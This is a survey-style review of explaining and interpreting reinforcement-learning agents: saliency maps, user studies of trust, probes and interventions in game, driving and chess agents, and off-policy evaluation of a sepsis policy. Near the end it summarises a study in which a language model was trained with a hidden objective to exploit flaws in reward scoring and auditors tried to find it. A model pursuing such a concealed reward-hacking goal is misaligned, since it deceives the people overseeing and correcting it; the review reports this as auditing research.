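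Researchers randomised the weights of image classifiers all at once, in stages, and one layer at a time. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from two methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights. The output of a program that only traced the outlines in a picture would not depend on them either. In a second test, they trained one network on correctly labelled pictures and another on the same pictures with shuffled labels. Maps that depend on what a network has learned should differ between the two.

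*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the first test depends on the pictures and the task. In one experiment, each picture contained a digit and a shape, and the researchers trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. This time guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network had learned to name, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The method is therefore better than the original test suggested. But passing such a test shows only that a map depends on the network, not that people interpret the map correctly.

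### Changing the game to check a claim

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) identified 46 claims, across 11 papers, that were based on saliency maps of reinforcement-learning agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to check as worded, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

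The researchers then tested three claims themselves, using versions of Breakout and Amidar in which they could move objects and change the score. When they moved the bricks, the game drew the new frame in the usual way. A blurred frame, by contrast, never occurs in ordinary play, so a network's response to it may mean little.

The first claim was that a Breakout agent learns to aim at the tunnel through the bricks. In the original frame, the saliency map was bright around the tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the bricks were shifted left and more salient when they were shifted right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. Whatever the agent had learned therefore depended on the tunnel's position.

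In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. The researchers repeatedly reset the score to zero, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward fell by varying amounts, usually because it died early, so the agent did depend on the displayed score. But the score's saliency changed over time in almost the same way in every version, so the maps could not be used to predict which changes would hurt the agent most.

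The third claim, based on watching the maps, was that enemies became more salient as they approached the player, as one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid them. But when the researchers measured 1,000 frames, they found no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency. Moving enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on their saliency.

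Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but cannot confirm them. They tested agents trained with a single method on two games, but the reason for their conclusion applies more widely. A map shows how an output changes when someone alters one frame, while a claim such as "the agent aims at tunnels" covers many frames, including some the agent has never encountered. Different rules can also produce the same map. For example, the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle had maps that looked sensible.

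### Predicting moves from maps and reward bars

Object saliency maps explain an agent's decisions only incompletely, and in one experiment they did not help people predict its next move significantly better than screenshots did. Iyer and colleagues had 40 people watch clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man and predict its next move. Before answering, half of them saw three screenshots from the clip, and the other half saw object saliency maps of the same frames. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%.

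The groups did differ on three of the ten clips. In one, 75% of the screenshot group expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, as a person might, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards some pellets. The map group also predicted better in a second clip, and the screenshot group predicted better in the third. Maps may help most when an agent doesn't play like a person, but there is little evidence for this.

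*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), by Anderson and colleagues, measured people's mental models, meaning their ideas of how an agent works. The study divided 124 people into four groups. One received no explanations, one saw saliency maps, one saw bars that split the agent's expected reward into its sources, and one saw both. People who saw both had significantly better mental models than those who saw neither.

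The bars accounted for more of this improvement than the maps did. People who saw bars scored significantly higher than people who didn't. People who saw maps also scored somewhat higher, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if maps had no effect. The bars may have helped more because they show what the agent expects to gain from an action, while a map shows only where the relevant pixels are.

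### Showing people the decisions that matter most

A passenger doesn't need to know exactly how a self-driving car will steer on an empty motorway, but does need to know what it will do when the car in front brakes hard. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, therefore proposed showing people an agent's behaviour in its critical states, where the choice of action matters most. They count a state s as critical if

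max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where Q(s, a) is again the expected return and t is a threshold. For the drinks-can robot with a low battery, recharging returns 1.71 and searching returns −1.7. The average is close to zero, so the gap is about 1.7. With a nearly full battery the gap might be tiny, and nobody would need to see that decision.

The main study compared two policies trained to steer a simulated car past slower traffic. The better one crashed about once in 700 time steps and the worse one about once in 640. These averages are similar, but the worse policy failed in a few simple situations that the other could handle. Each of the sixty participants learned about both policies from either ten critical states for each policy, randomly chosen states, or a one-minute recording. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic situations, seven of them critical.

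Of the three groups, only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one in the critical situations. When asked directly, they also tended to trust the better policy more, but the difference was not significant, so a study that relied on trust ratings could have missed the benefit.

The method has two weaknesses. First, a person has to notice when an important situation is missing from the list. Before their main study, Huang and colleagues gave 72 people made-up information about a Pong policy. Showing a wrong action greatly reduced people's trust, but leaving out a critical state did not significantly reduce it. Second, the list depends on the agent's own estimates of return. In the altered Amidar games that Witty and colleagues studied, the agent's estimates were always too high. A list based on such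 estimates may leave out a dangerous situation.

### An agent with no reasons to give

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes what one team in DARPA's explainable AI programme learned. The team began with an agent that could usually finish all or most of the first level of Amidar. It appeared to play cleverly, for instance by heading towards an enemy and turning into a side street at the last moment.

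The team wanted to produce explanations such as "It went west to avoid the enemy, and would have kept going if the enemy had not been there." To do this, their program had to test what the agent would do in slightly different scenes. The agent's reactions followed no consistent pattern, and the program produced no sensible explanations. After much debugging, the team began to suspect that the problem was in the agent rather than the program. When they altered the game in much the same ways as Witty and colleagues had, the agent's score fell sharply.

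The agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script calls for it, and who wouldn't know what to do in an unscripted scene. An explanation such as "It was avoiding the enemy" would have sounded plausible but been false. Trying to explain the agent was still worthwhile, because checking the explanations against altered scenes exposed a weakness that had not shown up in ordinary play.

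The team's final study used the strategy game StarCraft II. Players defended a base with two groups of marines and could hand one group over to a trained agent. The researchers had planted faults that made the agent fail in about a third of the attacks. One agent, for example, stopped shooting when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the number of marines was odd. The explanations listed the factors behind each action.

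Players understood the agent better and scored higher after receiving explanations. They learned when to use it, and some lured enemies out of the bottom left quarter to avoid triggering the fault. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. This account gives no sample size, so it is hard to judge how precise the result is.

Mistaken ideas about the agent were hard to correct. Players said things like "It is scared of the big enemies" about an agent that attacked whatever was nearest. Some understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. The researchers had to guide players through the explanations, have them read each one aloud and show them clear examples of good and bad play, which is much more help than a driver glancing at a dashboard would get.

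### Finding the cause of a failure

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, explain an agent's mistake by showing what the agent expected to see. Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The researchers trained a second network to work backwards from the action a user wanted and its result, and to generate the scene in which the agent would have chosen that action.

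The researchers tested the idea on 70 people, who watched agents try to make coffee in a simple simulated world with strange recipes. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object, which made every agent fail. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess would be right one time in 16. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 of the 70 also saw the scenes the agent expected.

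| Change to the scene | Correct with explanations | Correct without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed an object the agent didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

This is a large improvement, and participants took no longer to answer. However, they had to explain a failure that had already happened, which they could sometimes do by comparing two pictures. Someone deciding whether to use the agent would need to anticipate the failure.

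The explanations also increased people's trust, which the researchers counted as a success. But the researchers had deliberately trained these agents too narrowly, and participants had seen them fail in all four scenarios. If people came to trust the agents more, their trust became less accurate. They may instead have been reporting trust in the explanations, since one questionnaire item asked how wary they were of "the tool". It is reasonable to trust a tool that finds an agent's faults without trusting the agent.

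### Predicting the next move, with false statements included

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people predict an agent's actions. The method trains a decision tree to imitate the agent, finds the tests in the tree that lead to a particular action, and uses a language model to put them into plain words. The tree only imitates the agent, so Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies to it. In the study, 29 people watched an agent in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again.

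The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with the tree-based explanations as with no explanation. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right about 80% of the time. The researchers found no significant difference between these explanations and ones written by a human expert.

The odds were also about 14 times as high as with explanations that a language model wrote from recordings of the agent, without the tree. They were only four times as high as with no explanation, so the recording-based explanations may have been worse than none, although the study did not test this comparison. Still, participants showed no significant preference between the recording-based and tree-based explanations. In interviews, some said that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but that they liked it at least as much as the other one.

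Some explanations contained false statements. The researchers asked participants to mark any they noticed, but participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained them. The false statements also did not significantly affect how often people predicted correctly. Perhaps they concerned details irrelevant to the next move, but a study of 29 people could also easily miss a moderate effect. Even if such errors do not affect prediction, they would matter to an accident investigator who wanted the true reason for an action.

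The agents in these experiments followed hand-written strategies, such as exploring every room before clearing any rubble. This let the researchers check the explanations against the actual strategies, but it also guaranteed that each agent had a strategy to explain, which the Amidar agent did not. The method also needs named inputs and cannot yet work from images.

### What satisfaction ratings leave out

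Many studies ask people whether an explanation satisfied them or made them trust the system more. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) asked eight experienced strategy-game players to rate diagrams of an agent's play, which showed, for instance, how building a barracks leads to more soldiers and fewer enemies. On a scale from 1 to 5, the diagrams of particular moments averaged 4.63 for helping players understand the agent and 4.50 for satisfaction. The statement "I feel I can anticipate the agents' next moves" averaged 4.00.

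These ratings show that eight players liked the diagrams, but not that the diagrams were accurate, because nobody rated an inaccurate one. The researchers could have given some players a diagram of a different agent's play. If those players had been just as satisfied, the ratings would not be evidence of accuracy. This comparison resembles the test for warranted trust that Jacovi and colleagues proposed.

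The study also included a short prediction test, which is more relevant here. Players gave eight correct answers out of eight with the diagrams, and four out of eight with scores for each feature's importance. This is encouraging, but if each of the four wrong answers had been equally likely in either condition, all four would have come from players without the diagrams one time in 16. The researchers describe the study as exploratory and not designed for statistical comparisons.

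In a larger experiment, people's sense of how predictable a system was proved a poor guide to how well they predicted it. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, had 200 people study 20 outputs of a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then predict its labels for new sentences. Those who had seen the importance of each word as a coloured heatmap found the program more predictable than those who had seen it as a bar chart, but their predictions were no better.

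When the researchers made some versions of the program partly random, people predicted those versions less well but felt they were just as predictable as the others. After the researchers accounted for other factors, people who felt able to predict the program predicted it slightly better, while people who trusted it more predicted it worse. The program was a classifier rather than an agent, but its explanations were accurate by design, so these results cannot be due to false explanations.

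### Comparing trust with performance

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) measured how closely people's trust matched a system's performance. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. In a representative sample from the United Kingdom, 418 people each judged 15 outputs of a network that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin lesions. Each output came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map.

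Participants rated their trust in each output from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared each person's ratings with the network's performance on the cases that person saw. If someone's trust averages 80 but the network was right in only 60% of their cases, their trust is 20 points too high. An ordinary trust questionnaire would record only the high rating, which a designer who wanted people to trust the system would count as a success.

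Before the task, the researchers gave five groups different information about the network. Showing examples of confident or unconfident outputs made no reliable difference to calibration. One group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the output. On some measures of performance, this group's ratings of individual cases were calibrated differently from those of people who saw no examples. The researchers found no such effect on a general trust questionnaire after accounting for differences between people. Calibration also did not improve as people worked through the 15 cases. Everyone saw saliency maps, so the study does not show whether the maps helped.

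Each person saw one of five sets of cases. Which set they saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, compared with about 3% for the information they received beforehand. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed how well the network was doing. But part of the effect is arithmetic, because calibration is the distance between trust and performance. If everyone had given a trust rating of 70 every time, that distance would still have depended on which cases they saw. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

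Comparing average trust with average performance can also make trust look better calibrated than it is. Suppose a network is right in seven cases out of ten. One person gives every case a trust rating of 70. Another gives the seven correct outputs 90 and the three wrong ones 23, which also averages about 70. Both seem well calibrated, but only the second person knows when to ignore the network. A better measure would compare trust and performance case by case.

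For an agent, this means checking whether people take control when it is about to fail and leave it alone otherwise. Huang and colleagues came close to measuring this, but their participants judged still pictures and had nothing at stake. The StarCraft players made real choices during a game, and explanations helped them choose better. However, the researchers had planted the agent's faults, so they knew which situations the explanations needed to cover, which a hospital considering a dosing agent would not know.

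## Can study of an agent's internal workings predict its behaviour?

Someone who doesn't know an agent's faults might look for them inside its network. Researchers have tried this with agents that play games, drive simulated cars and browse websites, and they often find internal activity that makes sense to a person. To help someone decide whether to trust an agent, such a finding must predict how the agent will behave in a new situation.

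### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some property of the situation from a network's internal activity. Most probes are linear. For each possible answer k, the probe multiplies the activity g by a list of weights w, number by number, and adds the products:

score(k) = w(k) · g

The answer with the highest score is the probe's reading. In an intervention, researchers change the activity and watch whether the behaviour changes.

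Suppose the braking network had a third hidden unit, h3 = max(0, x), with a weight of 0 in the final sum. A probe could use h3 to tell perfectly whether the road is wet, but changing h3 would never affect the brakes. A successful probe therefore shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. An intervention on h1 shows that this unit can cause braking. On a wet road with no car ahead, h1 is 0, and setting it to 1 raises the final sum from −5 to 5, so the car brakes.

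A probe may also compute the property itself from raw information passing through the network. Researchers therefore keep probes small and compare them with probes given only the agent's input. A large intervention can put a network into a state it would never reach in use. Researchers can check for this by comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size, or reduce the risk by copying activity from a real situation.

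### Making a CoinRun agent blind to buzzsaws

In an early study of this kind, *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a network that had played the video game CoinRun for about two billion time steps. They grouped the activity in one of its layers into a few features and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the network's estimate of its chance of success. Several features matched objects in the game, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

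The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually explain the failures they examined. In one case, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The network has no memory, so the agent kept moving right and hit the buzzsaw when it reappeared. At another point, the estimated chance of success dropped from 94% to 85% for one time step because the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent's crouching figure. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers produced them after the events.

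The researchers then edited the weights to remove the network's response to one kind of hazard and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels each version failed, by cause.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
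| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit made the intended hazard much more dangerous and had little effect on the others, apart from enemies moving right, which can change direction. Studying the features had therefore correctly predicted how an edited agent would fail, but only partly how often. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent hit them in 32.20% of levels. The buzzsaw edit increased the collision rate by only about 39% as much, so the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

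Hilton and colleagues also trained networks on different numbers of levels. Two researchers judged how many of each network's features they could interpret, without being told how many levels it had trained on. These are averages over two networks of each kind:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
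| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels. The researchers suggest that varied training produces interpretable features because it forces a network to learn general properties of the game instead of memorising levels. If so, uninterpretable features could indicate that an agent will generalise badly. However, the ratings were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Testing the agent on new levels is a more reliable way to detect poor generalisation. Interpretable object features would also not show whether an agent is pursuing the coin or just moving right.

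### Two goals in a maze

Langosco's cheese-seeking agent allows a more direct test, because people could not easily tell whether, in a new maze, it would go to the cheese or towards the top right-hand corner, where the cheese had been in training. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for these goals in the network's activity.

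The researchers examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly follows the layout of the maze. In 11 channels, the activity was high where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these 11 channels, the researchers replaced their activity with activity from a different maze. At the point where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, its most likely move changed in 11% of cases if the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% if it was in different places. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

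Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. The researchers measured this by taking the typical probability of each correct step towards a target square and averaging it over all the squares. In mazes 13 squares wide, the average was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they had not found.

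They also recorded how the agent's internal activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this change from the activity made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to. It would therefore have been wrong to predict that the same change could both lower and raise the agent's interest in cheese.

The best forecast of which goal the unedited agent would pursue used three distances, such as the distance between the cheese and the top right-hand corner, and not the agent's internal activity. A simple statistical model based on these distances correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82.4% of new mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The internal study showed how to redirect the agent, which the distances could not do, but it did not improve on this forecast.

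### Reading plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban well although nobody programmed it to plan. The agent's network carries activity over from one move to the next and runs through its three layers three times before each move.

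The researchers trained a probe to predict, for every square on the board, whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The probe used only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for the square, and it did far better than a probe given the board itself. Drawn as arrows, its predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the predictions became more accurate.

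They then built levels with a short and a long route, and tried to make the agent choose the long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activity for squares on the short route, and the weights for the correct direction to the activity at the start of the long one. When the routes were for the agent, it took the long one in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer they changed. When the routes were for a box, the changes worked in 56% to 81% of levels. Random changes of similar size worked in 4% to 34%.

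The probes therefore predicted the agent's moves in unfamiliar levels, and the interventions showed that the plans affected those moves. In a simulated game, people can make the same forecast by running a copy of the agent to the end of the level. Reading a robot's plan would be more useful, because nobody can run the real world ahead of time.

### How the plan forms, and how to make it longer

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network of the same design makes its plans. They identified 59 of its 96 channels as "path channels". For example, a high number for a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent plans to push a box to the right from there. The network builds a route as follows:

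1. It marks squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Its weights copy each mark to the next square in the same direction, or less strongly around a corner, so routes grow from both ends.
3. When a route hits a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it.
4. If a box has two possible routes, the one with the stronger marks suppresses the other.

Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Changing the path channels also controlled the agent's next move better than changing activity in the directions found by probes, with success rates of 53.2% versus 20.7% for the agent's own movements. The probes had partly relied on channels that merely correlated with the plan, like h3 in the braking example.

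This account of the mechanism led to the surprising prediction that the agent would sometimes take a longer route when a shorter one was available. The agent usually takes the shortest route because its two ends normally meet first, but no part of the mechanism measures length. The researchers built a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and wrote both into the network's memory, each with two squares missing. The agent took the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it took the shorter one. Someone who had only watched the agent play would probably have predicted the first result incorrectly. This is a clear success for internal study, although the situation could arise only because the researchers had edited the agent's memory.

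The mechanism also explained why the agent failed on some larger boards. It had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and the marks faded as routes became longer. If each mark has 80% of the strength of the one before, only 0.4% of the original strength remains after 25 squares. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 would raise the 80% to 96%, leaving 36% of the original strength after 25 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 would raise it to 112%, so each mark would be stronger than the one before.

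The real network is more complicated, but strengthening the weights that maintain its plans had a similar effect. Multiplying them by 1.2 increased the largest zigzag level it could solve from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. It also solved a 40 by 40 version of another level that it had previously solved only at 20 by 20. (The paper's main text gives a factor of 1.4 for the 40 by 40 board, but its detailed account gives 1.2 and shows the network getting stuck at 1.4.) The researchers already knew that the agent failed on large boards, so they did not predict the failure, but they used the mechanism to find a repair that needed no further training.

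They found the same main structures in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on an agent after its developer retrains it. But they could not interpret 21 of the original network's channels, or explain why moving the agent by one square sometimes changed its plan.

### Driving policies that notice danger late

Agents in traffic have to predict what other road users will do. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied three models trained on recordings of real traffic: a policy that copies human drivers, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and a model that predicts the paths of several vehicles. The researchers trained probes to read where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later.

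In simulated drives that ended in a collision, the first two policies' internal signals for the area close to the car became strong only in the last second. The researchers conclude that the policies detected the dangerous vehicle too late to avoid it. A late signal could be the basis for an alarm, but the researchers looked only at these drives. If the policies usually avoid a collision when the signal comes early, most collisions will follow a late signal. Engineers would also need to know how often the signal is late in drives that end safely.

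The researchers changed the internal activity for one nearby vehicle so that it represented a different future position. They then used a second probe to read the policy's plan for its own car, which changed in 36 of 59 cases for the policy that copies drivers, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning policy and 40 of 64 for the third model. In some of these cases they had corrected a wrong prediction, and the new plan was often safer. However, a change in the plan that a probe reads is weaker evidence than a change in how the car drives.

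A simple behavioural test revealed another weakness. When the researchers removed all the other vehicles, which should have made driving easier, the policies left the road more often. They had apparently come to rely on other vehicles being there.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to look for human chess concepts in its network, from the simple, such as a passed pawn, to a full evaluation of a position. They probed throughout the network and at many points in training to trace when and where each concept appeared.

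Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that people did not already have. They gave four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, chess positions that illustrated these concepts. After studying examples with AlphaZero's solutions, all four became better at solving positions of this kind. Concepts taken from the network's internal activity thus helped people find its preferred moves. But the study was small, the players may have improved partly through practice, and weaker players might not be able to learn the concepts.

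Concepts found in ordinary chess may not help when the rules change. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes another network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level (rated 2750) but is closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

### What a capable agent must know

The Sokoban network's weights represented where each push would move a box, so the network contained part of a model of its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any sufficiently capable agent, whatever its design, must have learned such a model, meaning an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

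The theorem has several conditions. The environment must have a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and its probabilities must not change. The agent must see the whole state and accept goals made of up to n steps in sequence, including a choice between two such sequences. For each of these goals, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of P with an error of at most

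√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101. The proof shows how to recover the estimate by offering the agent choices. For example, an experimenter could tell a robot to pick up a can either at most 70 times in 100 attempts or more than 70 times, and watch which goal it pursues. If the robot pursues the "more than" goal when the threshold is 70 but the "at most" goal when it is 71, it acts as if each attempt has about a 70% chance of success.

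Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. They also proved that the result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can act perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

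Recovery needs only the agent's behaviour, so an outsider without access to the weights could do it. This weakens the case for looking inside an agent to learn what it knows about the world, but recovery is less helpful for predicting what the agent will do. The method assumes that the agent is pursuing the goal it was given, whereas the agents in the CoinRun and maze experiments had learned a different one. The bound is also weak for rare events, so an agent could satisfy the theorem and still be badly wrong about a rare catastrophe. With n at 101 and δ at 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 0.001 can be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself.

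### Predicting a language-model agent's mistakes

Language-model agents are much larger than these game-playing agents and face more varied situations. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a language-model agent that browses live websites. At each step, the agent receives a list of available actions and has to choose one. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, it instead invented an action, such as typing into a search box that the page didn't have.

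A probe could partly predict these invented actions before the agent had written a word. On browsing sessions not used to train it, the probe had an AUC of 0.80, meaning that when it compared a step with an invented action to a valid step, it gave the invented one a higher score 80% of the time. Changing the agent's internal activity along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At those rates, in 1,000 steps with 326 invented actions, the change would correct about 277 and spoil about 47.

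This does forecast behaviour, but the intervention lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. The researchers also failed to find a small part of the network that was responsible, and their best attempt to fix the problem by adjusting particular components corrected only 8.9% of the mistakes. A short program that compared each action with the list would catch every mistake of this kind before the agent acted. A probe would be more useful for mistakes that are harder to check.

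The researchers also tried existing sparse autoencoders, and found no interpretable features behind the invented actions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported similarly poor results in March 2025, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were not in the training data. Simple probes on the network's ordinary activity worked very well, but probes that used the autoencoders' features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. The team therefore made autoencoder research a lower priority. The simple probes also read internal activity, so the result is evidence against autoencoders but not against studying a network's internal workings.

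### Looking for hidden objectives

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether investigators could discover a language model's goal. They trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score models' answers during reinforcement learning, such as a made-up preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model also exploited flaws that its training documents described but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. Someone who knew its objective could therefore have predicted behaviour that its rewards did not directly teach.

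Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three discovered it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and carefully chosen prompts. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. This suggests that greater access helps, but the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison does not show how much the weights contributed. Another limitation is that the researchers had planted the objective, and the teams knew there was something to find.

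Problems that arise by accident may be harder to find. Suppose a model began to perform worse on one kind of task, with no indication of this in its output. Its developers might notice by comparing its results on matched tasks, but they would struggle to predict which other tasks it might do badly unless they also found the cause. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods of studying networks' internal workings are good enough to address serious failures that behavioural methods handle poorly.

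## What has been asked of agents in medicine, driving and other high-stakes uses

Hospitals, regulators and AI companies have had to make decisions about agents while interpretability methods are still immature. They have mostly wanted evidence about outcomes, such as deaths and crashes. That evidence can be hard to get even for an agent without a deep network.

### A sepsis policy in a table

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure often falls dangerously low. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning to look for better doses in hospital records. Their agent, the AI Clinician,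 learned from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one American hospital:

1. The researchers divided each patient's record into four-hour periods and collected 48 facts about each period, such as vital signs and laboratory results.
2. A clustering program sorted the periods into 750 groups with similar values. Each group was a state.
3. Five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions.
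4. A patient who survived for 90 days earned the agent a reward of 100, and a patient who died earned it −100.
5. The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another, left out transitions that they had seen fewer than five times, and calculated which action had the highest expected return in each state.

The finished policy is a table with 750 rows, each giving a dose for each of the two treatments. The researchers tested it on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units. They estimated a return of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors' own decisions. Patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's advice also had the lowest death rate.

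A doctor can read the dose in any row of this table, but not the reason for it. Even a full account of how the doses were calculated would not show whether they help patients. The records can mislead, as they did with pneumonia and asthma. Because doctors give more drugs to sicker patients, a drug that saves lives can look harmful unless the states capture how sick each patient was.

### Scoring a policy on other people's decisions

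Trying an unproven policy on patients could have killed some of them, so the researchers used off-policy evaluation. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) defines this as evaluating a policy using experience collected under a different one. A common method is importance weighting, which gives each patient's record a weight:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / μ(a₂|s₂)] × …

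Here π is the probability that the new policy would choose the action the doctor chose, and μ is the probability that doctors choose it. There is one fraction for each decision. The estimated return of the new policy is the average of w × R over all records, where R is each patient's return.

Suppose a fixed policy always recommends one action in each state, and doctors choose that action 60% of the time. Each agreement multiplies a record's weight by 1/0.6, and a single disagreement makes it zero. Over 15 decisions, the share of records that match throughout is 0.6¹⁵, or about five in 10,000, and each of those five has a weight of about 2,100. If four of the five patients survived, the estimated return is 64, and if three survived, it is 21. One patient's outcome changes the estimate by 43 points, which is more than the AI Clinician's estimated advantage of 28 points over doctors.

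Komorowski and colleagues reduced this problem in two ways. They divided by the total weight instead of the number of records, which keeps the estimate within the possible range of returns. They also evaluated a softened policy that followed the table 99% of the time and chose another action the other 1%, so a record with a disagreement still counted a little. But if the doctors in the example always chose the same alternative in the other 40% of cases, one disagreement would still cut a record's weight by a factor of about 1,600.

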